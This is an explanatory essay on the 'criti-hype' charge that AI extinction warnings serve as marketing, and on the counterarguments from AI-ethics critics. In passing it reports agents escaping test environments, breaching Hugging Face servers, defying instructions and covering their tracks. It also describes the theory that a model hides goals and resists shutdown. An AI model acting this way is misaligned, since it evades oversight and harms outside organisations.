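# "Criti-hype" and the AI-ethics case against warnings of extinction from AI

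## What "criti-hype" means, and whether extinction warnings are a sales pitch

Criti-hype is criticism that accepts the exaggerated claims of a technology's sellers and turns them into warnings. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term in 2021 with a range of fashionable technologies in mind. Critics of the AI industry have since used it to explain why some of the people who build the most advanced AI systems say publicly that those systems could kill everyone, while their companies keep building and selling them. According to these critics, the warnings help sell the systems.

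An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects; here the term always refers to risks from AI. Present harms are damage that people attribute to AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest, surveillance, exploited labour and polluted information. Hype is a claim about what a technology can do, or soon will do, that goes beyond the evidence. A moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to a threat, usually focused on a group or a new technology, so calling a warning a panic is a comment on people's fear rather than on the technology's power.

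### Vinsel's concept

Vinsel defines criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The process Vinsel described starts when an entrepreneur or a company's press office announces that some technology will soon transform society. A critic believes the prediction of enormous change but foresees disasters instead of the promised benefits. Vinsel compares the result to startup press releases covered "with hellscapes", in a passage that Belshaw quotes at length in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. This is worse than ordinary error because readers now hear that the technology is as powerful as the seller claimed from someone who appears to have no interest in selling it.

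Social media is an easy example. Belshaw found Vinsel's essay through the writer Cory Doctorow, who uses "mind-control ray" as a mocking name for the technology that Mark Zuckerberg describes to Meta's investors, which is supposedly so good at making people buy things that investors should pour money into the company. A critic who warns that Facebook can steer its users' minds helps Meta by accepting the claim that would be most valuable to advertisers, whereas asking whether the advertisements work at all would not help the company in this way.

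Vinsel's complaint covered self-driving cars, genetic engineering, the "sharing economy", blockchain and cryptocurrencies as well as AI. His targets included credulous journalists, as well as academics who since at least the 1990s had won grants to study the social and moral side of one "emerging technology" after another. He thought many of these academics had repeated or even exaggerated the industry's promises when discussing the risks. In his account, the critics also gained money and attention, separately from whatever the sellers gained.

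In 2024 Vinsel extended his complaint into advice about what to study, which Neil Selwyn, who researches education and technology at Monash University, describes in *Start Where the Pain Is*, published in Critical Studies of Education & Technology. Vinsel argued that scholars who say they care about suffering keep choosing to study "barely existing" technologies, when most suffering that involves technology involves dull, familiar ones. He advised them to start with people who are being hurt, by bad housing, dirty water or insecure work, and only then look for the part technology plays. His model is Julia Ticona's research on precarious workers. Ticona recruited people in phone shops, petrol stations and convenience stores and learned how mobile phones fitted into their working lives. Her subjects pointed to the harm of being included, on bad terms, in a system that profits from inequality,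 whereas a study that began with the apps would probably have asked who lacked access to them.

Selwyn thinks many education firms have little intention of deploying emotion-detecting cameras or brain-wave headbands in classrooms at scale, and instead want to develop the idea of such products because it attracts investment. A scathing academic attack helps keep the idea in circulation. This argument works best for products hardly anyone uses. AI systems are now very widely used, so it no longer fits them as a whole, but it may still fit the superintelligence in extinction warnings, which does not exist yet.

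### From outside critics to insiders

In Vinsel's version the seller and the critic are different people, and the critic is a dupe. The word's meaning has since changed. A podcast note at Vice applied it to claims that AI will ruin us all, made by people who are "selling something". The Nation (2024) complained, without using the word, that technology insiders regularly proclaim the apocalyptic threat of their own inventions, which benefits entrepreneurs. By October 2026 the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones was defining criti-hype, in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, as the use of "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech", which makes the seller and the critic the same person.

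The change affects what an accuser has to show. Under Vinsel's definition, it was enough that a seller made a false claim and a critic repeated it, whatever either of them intended. Jones writes of self-promotion that masquerades as self-criticism, which implies that the speaker is knowingly pretending. An accuser can still apply the word to insiders in Vinsel's milder sense, by saying that their warnings sell the product whatever they believe. Much of the argument that broke out in September 2026 depended on which of these accusations people were making.

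### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon spent three years at the AI companies OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation on X and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every field. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon gave no probability of his own. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure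 it operates under, but did not call it fake.

The episode was unusual because someone who was staying replied. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks then posted that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. The computer scientist Cal Newport reproduced both posts in an angry response and found them more shocking than the resignation.

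On 16 September the British writer Richard Seymour answered all of them in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which the site Africa Is a Country republished two days later as *The extinction pitch*. Seymour wrote that an industry's claim that its own product could wipe out humanity is exactly what "criti-hype" means. His main argument concerns the word "goal". According to a theory that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine may pick up an unintended goal in training, hide it, and acquire further goals such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. Seymour replies that a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. Researchers may describe a model as wanting something because the description predicts its behaviour, but this identifies a regularity in what an engineered object does, not a cause inside it that could produce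 new goals. Criti-hype, he says, exploits the slip from describing a model's behaviour in this way to assuming that such a cause exists.

Seymour also says he does not doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger. He argues that the belief is commercially useful because people sincerely hold it. On this reasoning, if the danger is real and someone will build the technology regardless, conscientious people had better build it first, and so the risk becomes the justification for the company. Coxon, an insider who rejects this reasoning, describes Anthropic's thinking in nearly the same terms. Seymour does call Hubinger's post "officially sanctioned, even approved", which would make it something like corporate communication. But Stanciuc describes the post as unprompted, and Hubinger himself used the word "personally".

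Jacobin published a reply the next day, Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). It criticizes a post on X in which Seymour, much more bluntly than in the essay, dismissed AI risk as "100 percent bullshit" and a public-relations game. Phillips concedes that the criti-hype argument looks reasonable after cryptocurrency and the Metaverse, and after earlier scares about overpopulation, the Y2K bug and black holes from the Large Hadron Collider. Phillips names Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, as perhaps the argument's most vocal proponents. But past false alarms do not rule out a real danger, and Phillips argues that the plausibility of criti-hype is no substitute for examining the evidence about the danger itself.

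The two writers disagree about one piece of that evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Seymour argues that the models did what they were set up to do rather than going rogue, and that the fault lay with a careless company. OpenAI had relaxed their refusals for the test, attached them to software built for cyberattacks, and set them tasks whose solutions the models inferred were on a Hugging Face server. Phillips stresses that the models defied explicit instructions to stay off the web, worked together, and tried to cover their tracks. Both accept that the models got around their restrictions. The thermostat comparison does not help much here, since the servers were breached whether or not the models have anything that deserves to be called a goal.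 But a breach of one company's servers is very far from extinction, and Seymour's explanation, a test with badly set limits, accounts for a good part of what happened.

### Hubinger's estimate as a test case

Whether Hubinger's post was criti-hype depends on four things that the term conflates: whether the post is critical, whether it accepts the seller's view of what the technology can do, whether that view is exaggerated, and whether the seller benefits.

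Hubinger's statement does criticise his employer, if gently. He said the company was doing its best, but that it lacked a plan for the most important problem it faces and was not clearly on track to find one. The statement also adopts the seller's view of capability, since Hubinger works for the seller and assumes that superintelligence is near enough to need a plan.

Exaggeration is harder, and it helps to split the estimate in two. Suppose, for simplicity, that AI could kill everyone only by way of a superintelligence. Then

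P(extinction) = P(superintelligence) × P(extinction, given superintelligence).

Someone might think superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, and a 25% chance of causing extinction if it does. Their overall estimate of extinction would be 12.5%, close to Hubinger's. (The 50% and 25% are only an illustration; Hubinger gave just the total.) Someone who gives superintelligence a 2% chance of arriving cannot put the risk above 2%, however dangerous they think it would be. The charge of criti-hype is about how likely superintelligence is to arrive, because that estimate can rest on the seller's claims about the product. Someone who accepts that estimate but thinks the chance of extinction given superintelligence is far too high would be accusing Hubinger of alarmism, a different mistake that does much less to flatter the product.

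Whether Hubinger's post is criti-hype in Vinsel's sense depends on whether superintelligence within a decade is a reasonable forecast, and Hubinger's salary has no bearing on that. If the forecast is a fantasy, the post repeats a sales claim in a frightened tone. If it is reasonable, the post is a warning, and its only fault is that it came from inside the company.

Whether Anthropic gains from the warning also doesn't settle whether it is true. A man who sells fire alarms profits from saying that a house's wiring is dangerous, but the way to find out whether he is right is to inspect the wiring. His interest is a reason to ask an electrician who sells nothing instead of taking his word for it. Hubinger's post offered an opinion and little argument, so readers are entitled to discount it because of its source. That leaves the claim unproved but doesn't show that it is false. Calling things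 hype may also be a poor use of critics' effort. Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, who are thoroughly hostile to the AI industry, worry in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* that exposing AI as snake oil, or doom talk as advertising, is "dangerously inadequate" when officials revoke visas because an AI tool flagged someone's speech.

### Who gains from the warnings

Whether the industry gains from extinction warnings is still worth asking for its own sake, since the sales-pitch claim is about how the industry behaves. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), by Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the best short case for that claim. He argues that because AI is extremely expensive and its business model remains speculative, investors have to believe they are buying a share in the most powerful technology in history. Warnings that AI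 might end history encourage that belief, and they also suggest that it can handle everyday work such as email. Serazio points out that an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in much the same language as Coxon's, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", and that a statement can be both an alarm and an advertisement. The Canadian critic Paris Marx similarly argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that disaster stories generate press and impress investors.

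Seymour noted in September that apocalyptic claims had not hurt valuations, and put Anthropic's at $965 billion. On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, in the largest initial public offering on record. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the stock closed its first day up 17%, at a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion. This shows that investors will buy shares in a company whose own staff talk about extinction, but not that they bought because of the talk. They were also buying products that sell, and might have paid as much, or more, for a company that never mentioned extinction.

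Serazio argues for the effect but does not measure it, and a valuation can't show it without a comparison. A fair test would show similar investors or customers the same product with and without an extinction warning, then compare how capable they judged it and what they would pay. One finding in Serazio's own research weighs slightly against his argument. In more than seventy television commercials for AI, he reports themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that companies prefer a cheerful message when they pay for it themselves.

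The warnings also create problems for the people supposed to profit from them. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already announced plans for a bill to pause advanced AI research, agreed with Coxon and pointed out that the people building the technology admit the danger, Fortune reported. Brian Merchant, who flatly denies that AI will exterminate anyone, suggests in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) that the idea may nonetheless fuel the movement against the big technology companies. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* turns the supposed advertisement into an argument against the product. Coxon also reports that many executives and senior researchers choose sober phrasing for the press and express their fear in private. One would expect a marketing campaign to do the opposite, though this is one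 man's testimony about his former colleagues.

Some people who warn of extinction have nothing to sell. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, nonetheless treats extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the public-relations explanation is "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades, to before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. In the record at openparliament.ca, he also allows that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product. Krueger is right about the dates, so the companies did not invent the fear, though they may now find it useful.

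Phillips lists independent academics, whistleblowers and officials among those who want stronger precautions, including Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. Bailey's warning was about systemic risk to banks, so it is good evidence that outsiders take advanced AI seriously, but it isn't evidence about extinction. Some of the experts who supported Coxon are not outsiders. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, was about to join a safety team at OpenAI's nonprofit. He spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The more than 1,100 people who signed a July 2026 letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI worked for the AI companies themselves (Fortune, 2026).

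A company's actions should tell us more than its words, because a company that only wanted to sound dangerous would have no reason to give anything up. In September OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. At the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. These were real sacrifices in a close race, but small ones. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In a response to Amodei, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would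 postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei's announcement also came eleven days after the share offering, when the money had already been raised.

Someone convinced that the warnings are a sales pitch can explain even this, by saying that a model too deceptive to release is the best advertisement of all. But if releasing a model shows greed and withholding it shows marketing, then no behaviour could count against the claim, and we learn nothing about these companies from it. Its defenders need to say what a sincerely frightened company would do differently. One reasonable answer is that it would stop for a year, which neither company has done.

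The sales-pitch claim has the most trouble explaining a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, organised on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web (2026) in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers counted more than 1,000 names within a week. If fear of extinction were simply the industry's advertising, it would be strange for people who hold that fear to attack the industry's most valuable share sale. Investors bought the shares anyway, and Seymour could fairly reply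 that such an attack still makes the product sound powerful to them, which is more or less what Vinsel said about critics.

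## The case made by Bender, Gebru and their co-authors

Well before ChatGPT made language models famous, Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru were arguing that people overrate them. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru is a computer scientist who used to help lead Google's research on AI ethics. The AI-ethics critics discussed here are Bender, Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Alex Hanna and others who make similar arguments, though many people who work on AI ethics disagree with them. Like Vinsel, they object to warnings that repeat a seller's claims, but they started from a technical view of what a language model is.

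### What the four authors wrote in 2021

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major, also a linguist, and Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", asked whether language models could be too big. Fortune (2023) reported that the paper contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru.

They defined a language model as a system trained to predict a piece of text from the text around it. Developers were making these systems larger very quickly. BERT, which the authors' table dates to 2019, had 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Switch-C, two years later, had about 1.6 trillion. This growth used a lot of energy. The authors cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a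 year. They were most concerned about who bore the environmental harm. Floods were driving people from their homes in Sudan, and the sea was rising around the Maldives, while developers built ever larger models for English and nothing comparable for Sudanese Arabic or Dhivehi.

Size did not make the training data representative either. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. The people who cleaned another large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual. This may have removed pornography, but it also removed pages where gay and transgender people wrote about their own lives. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors wanted developers to budget for documenting their data and to collect no more than they could document.

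The paper's title comes from its argument about meaning. People work out what a speaker or writer intends, even when they know nothing about the writer, and they can't help doing the same with a machine's text. The authors argued that a language model has learned only from the form of language and has no intention for a reader to find. They described it as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, which makes it a stochastic, or random, parrot. Readers who supply the missing meaning may trust the result. The authors' example was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

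At the end of the paper, they listed dangers ranging from pollution to wrongful arrest, but did not include a machine escaping human control. They also warned that hype misleads the public about what these models can do, and that synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. Both complaints became central to their case against extinction warnings.

### The pause letter and the reply

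In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which has collected more than 31,000 signatures. The letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its first sentence says that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The footnote to that sentence lists twelve works, starting with the Stochastic Parrots paper.

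The four authors answered the letter on 31 March in a statement published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including "provenance and watermarking systems" to help people tell real media from synthetic, and had raised watermarking themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds", according to excerpts in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

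Bender, Gebru and their co-authors wanted regulation of companies. Coldewey (2023) quotes their demands at length in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*. Companies should have to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, disclose their training data and the design of their models, and be accountable for what their products produce. They also asked regulators to prevent exploitative labour practices. They rejected the idea that society had to adapt to whatever the companies built. They described the race to build larger models as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", in a passage reproduced in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, and argued that governments could constrain those decisions.

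Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing someone only meant claiming that they endorsed the sentence in question. This is a poor defence, because the sentence was about systems with "human-competitive intelligence", while the four had found risks in language models, which they considered unintelligent and argued do not understand language at all. The institute did better in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on the same day as their statement. It answered the charge of hype directly, saying that current systems were already competitive with people at a wide variety of tasks, that much more general systems might arrive sooner than many expected, and that the institute could be wrong about this.

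Two months later several hundred executives and researchers, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported. Bender and Hanna, a sociologist and then DAIR's director of research, responded that August in Scientific American with *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They compared ChatGPT to an enormous Magic 8 Ball, the toy that answers questions at random, and said that users treat ChatGPT's output as an answer because they phrased their prompt as a question. They also accused companies of justifying apocalyptic talk with "junk science". Their examples were a Microsoft paper that claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 and OpenAI's technical report on the model. The pause letter had cited both as its evidence that AI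 was becoming competitive with humans.

The critics claim that extinction talk works as a sales pitch and distracts from present harms. They also make three other arguments, each of which could be right even if the others are wrong. The first is that warnings of extinction make AI seem more capable than it is. The second is that talk of a machine's will lets the people who built it avoid blame. The third is that the fear of extinction comes from a dangerous ideology.

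### Longtermism and TESCREAL

In their statement, the four named the ideology of longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Critics fear that longtermists will sacrifice people alive today for the sake of the trillions who could live in the future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* is a guide to a paper in which Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed this charge. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, a group of overlapping movements whose members tend to hope that technology will transform humanity, or to give great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence through these movements back to Anglo-American eugenics, and argue that its supporters use the language of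 safety to evade accountability.

Torres also argues that longtermists helped to create the industry they now fear. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres says that longtermists promoted general AI as humanity's saviour, billionaires believed them and companies started building it, and now the same people are panicking at the speed of progress. If this is right, it would be a good reason to distrust their judgement about what to do next, though it has no bearing on whether the machines are dangerous.

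In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label identifies assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. The label covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he thinks AI will kill everyone, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying AI causes deaths. Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who believes that AI might cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it, whatever they think about the distant future.

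Brennan is right about this. Suppose someone gives no weight to people who are not yet born but thinks there is, to pick a number for illustration, a 1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive today. The expected toll is 80 million deaths, which is reason enough to worry. Someone who thinks the chance is zero will not worry, even if they care a great deal about people in the year 3000. So the TESCREAL argument may explain why rich people fund work on extinction, but it cannot settle whether that work is worthwhile.

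In chapter six of *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna make their own version of the point about shared assumptions. They describe "doomers", who fear that AI will destroy us, and "boosters", who promise that it will save us, as two faces of one coin. They say both groups believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous, powerful and, if we are careful, good for us. This description fits the pause letter well, since its drafters looked forward to a long "AI summer" once the dangers were under control, but it fits other warnings badly. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it, and the institute lists more than 134,000 signatures. People who want to ban a technology do not think it is inevitable, and many of them do not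 expect it to be good for us.

Doomers and boosters do both believe that AI is becoming very powerful, and Bender and Hanna have not changed their position on this. In September 2026, nine days after Coxon resigned, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) published *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, a reading list for people frightened by the news. They wrote of "yet another 'whistleblower'" and of policymakers falling for what was ultimately Big Tech's narrative. They also reprinted two passages from the book, the one about the coin and another in which Bender and Hanna call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin, or even nonexistent.

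### Are the warnings inflated?

In their 2023 essay, Bender and Hanna doubted OpenAI's claim that its models could solve problems that were not in their training data. They pointed out that nobody could check, because OpenAI would not describe the data. This was a reasonable objection, because a perfect exam score shows very little if the answers might have been in the training data, and GPT-4's training data included much of the internet.

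One can test the claim without seeing the training data by giving a model a problem that nobody has solved, because the data can't contain the answer. HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

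Mathematics provides many more cases. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) mentions that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October. Almost all of the 268 graduate students and postdocs in the paper's survey had answered before then, and about 70% already thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

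Defenders of the "stochastic parrot" description can say that the training data contained the methods, even if it didn't contain the answers, and that people chose the problems. Both are true, but mathematicians also learn their methods from others and often take their problems from them. A stronger reply is that the systems have changed since 2021. Eryk Salvaggio, a writer on AI who firmly sides with the critics, explains in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* (2026) that engineers now give models questions whose answers a computer can check, and reward the kinds of text that lead to correct answers. He accepts that models can now do more than repeat patterns from their original data, but he still calls them stochastic parrots because they work by predicting the next piece of text.

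He may be right about the mechanism, but then the word "parrot" no longer tells us much about what a model can do. Nor does the claim that models have no access to meaning. In 2021 the four authors supported that claim partly with experiments in which language models did badly once researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions. That evidence was about performance, so better performance can overturn it. They also had a theoretical argument that a system that learns only from the form of language can never learn its meaning. If this argument is correct, it remains so however many theorems the system proves, so it gives no reason to expect the system to fail at anything. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme because the attack worked, without having to decide whether Claude had understood it.

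Ordinary paid work is a better guide to what most people would notice, and here the evidence is more mixed. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is a very large improvement, though the model still fell short on most of the projects.

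The earlier figure also partly vindicates the critics. The pause letter's drafters wrote in March 2023 that AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". Two and a half years later, systems much better than GPT-4 could match a professional on only one freelance project in forty. The comparison is a little unfair to the drafters, because a whole project is harder than a single task, but it was reasonable at the time to call their language inflated. The critics' mistake was to treat the weakness of existing models as permanent. The drafters' claim was a poor description of AI in 2023, but it is much closer to the truth in 2026.

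The critics' warning about fluent falsehoods has lasted better. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models in the world, gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of admitting that it did not know, the firm reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The model was at its maximum effort setting. The figure leaves out every question it got right, so its overall error rate is lower. But a reader who does not know the answer has no easy way to tell the guesses from the facts, which is the danger that the four authors described in 2021. Such frequent guessing seems avoidable, because the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was only 4%, the firm found in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

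None of this shows that AI could kill everyone. A system that can break a signature scheme might be unable to do that, or have no tendency to try. Warnings of extinction depend on systems more capable than today's, and forecasts about them could still be exaggerated. But the critics can no longer show that by calling today's systems Magic 8 Balls.

### Who is responsible for what a model does

The argument about misplaced agency still holds despite all this progress. In their 2023 statement the four wrote that harms from AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They thought that talk of digital minds misleads people by encouraging them to trust a chatbot's output and to blame the machine rather than its maker when something goes wrong.

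In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Many headlines called the agents "rogue". Salvaggio, like Seymour, rejects the word because he thinks it presents a series of human decisions as a machine's misbehaviour. He worries less about an intelligence emerging in the machine than about human intelligence "retreating" behind it.

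This objection holds even if the agents are capable, and if anything it becomes stronger as they improve. A company that has trained a model to break into computers, and measured how well it does so, can't plausibly claim that nobody foresaw it breaking into a bank, as a company with a feeble chatbot could.

The objection holds even if the agents have wills of their own. A dog has a will of its own, and in many places its owner still has to pay when it bites someone. So talk of a machine's goals need not excuse anyone. Coxon believes that AI could kill everyone and blames the companies by name for that danger. The pause letter described digital minds that not even their creators could control, which does sound like an excuse prepared in advance. But it also said that decisions about such minds should not be left to "unelected tech leaders", and called for companies to be liable for the harm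 their AI causes.

The critics are right that builders should answer for what they build, and someone who fears extinction can agree. The two sides disagree about whether that is enough. Liability makes companies careful because they have to pay for harm they cause. This works for wrongful arrests and stolen data, but it would be little use against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue and a company cannot lose more than it owns, however many people it endangers. Rules that apply before a system is released do not have this weakness. The four also asked for some such rules, including requirements to disclose training data and model designs, which let outsiders object while there is still time to prevent harm.

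## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

The AI-ethics critics also argue that fear of extinction leaves less attention for the harm that AI systems do today. In the spring of 2026 Bender told the BBC that AI companies were in effect saying "look over here", and "never mind the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation", as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru complains that executives market their systems as "superintelligent" instead of discussing how unreliable those systems are, and lobby to police themselves so that existing laws will not make them liable. She calls this regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to restrain them.

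The distraction claim is that attention to existential risk leaves present harms with less attention, money or legislation than they would have received if nobody had warned of extinction. Suppose a newspaper runs ten articles a week about AI, eight of them about discrimination. After a wave of extinction warnings, it runs thirty, twelve of them about discrimination. Discrimination's share has fallen from 80% to 40%, but there are more articles about it than before. A falling share is therefore weak evidence of distraction, and so is heavy coverage of extinction by itself.

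The word "distraction" also implies that the attention has gone to something less deserving. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, argues that this is the real disagreement, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. That is mostly right, but whether talk of extinction draws any attention from present harms is a question of fact, and people on both sides have answered it confidently without checking the evidence.

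The claim also has supporters who have little else in common with Gebru. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) lists both her and Nick Clegg as proponents. Clegg made a similar argument as president of global affairs at Meta.

The evidence needed depends on whose attention is supposed to have moved. Individuals' worries, media coverage, research and funding, and the issues governments and companies act on could each change without the others.

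### What people worry about

The best evidence is about individuals. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them all in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would not differ between topics.

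Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The extinction headlines did work as warnings. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of present harms was less consistent:

| Rating of present harms | Earlier study | Study 3 (June 2024) |
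|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Only the 0.18 rise is statistically significant after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested. The fall of 0.42 is the only result that fits the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold (an adjusted *p* of 0.051, against 0.05). It deserves to be taken seriously, but it did not reappear in Study 3, which was larger and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The published figures for Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one looks unlikely, at least among Americans (Study 3 had no British participants).

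In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes summarised the result in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

The experiments are a good test of whether reading five headlines makes people care less about bias a few minutes later, but they can't show what years of such headlines do. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas an editor with one front page, a foundation with a fixed budget or a legislature with time for one AI bill has to trade one off against the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human-like, likewise treats the result as evidence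 against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

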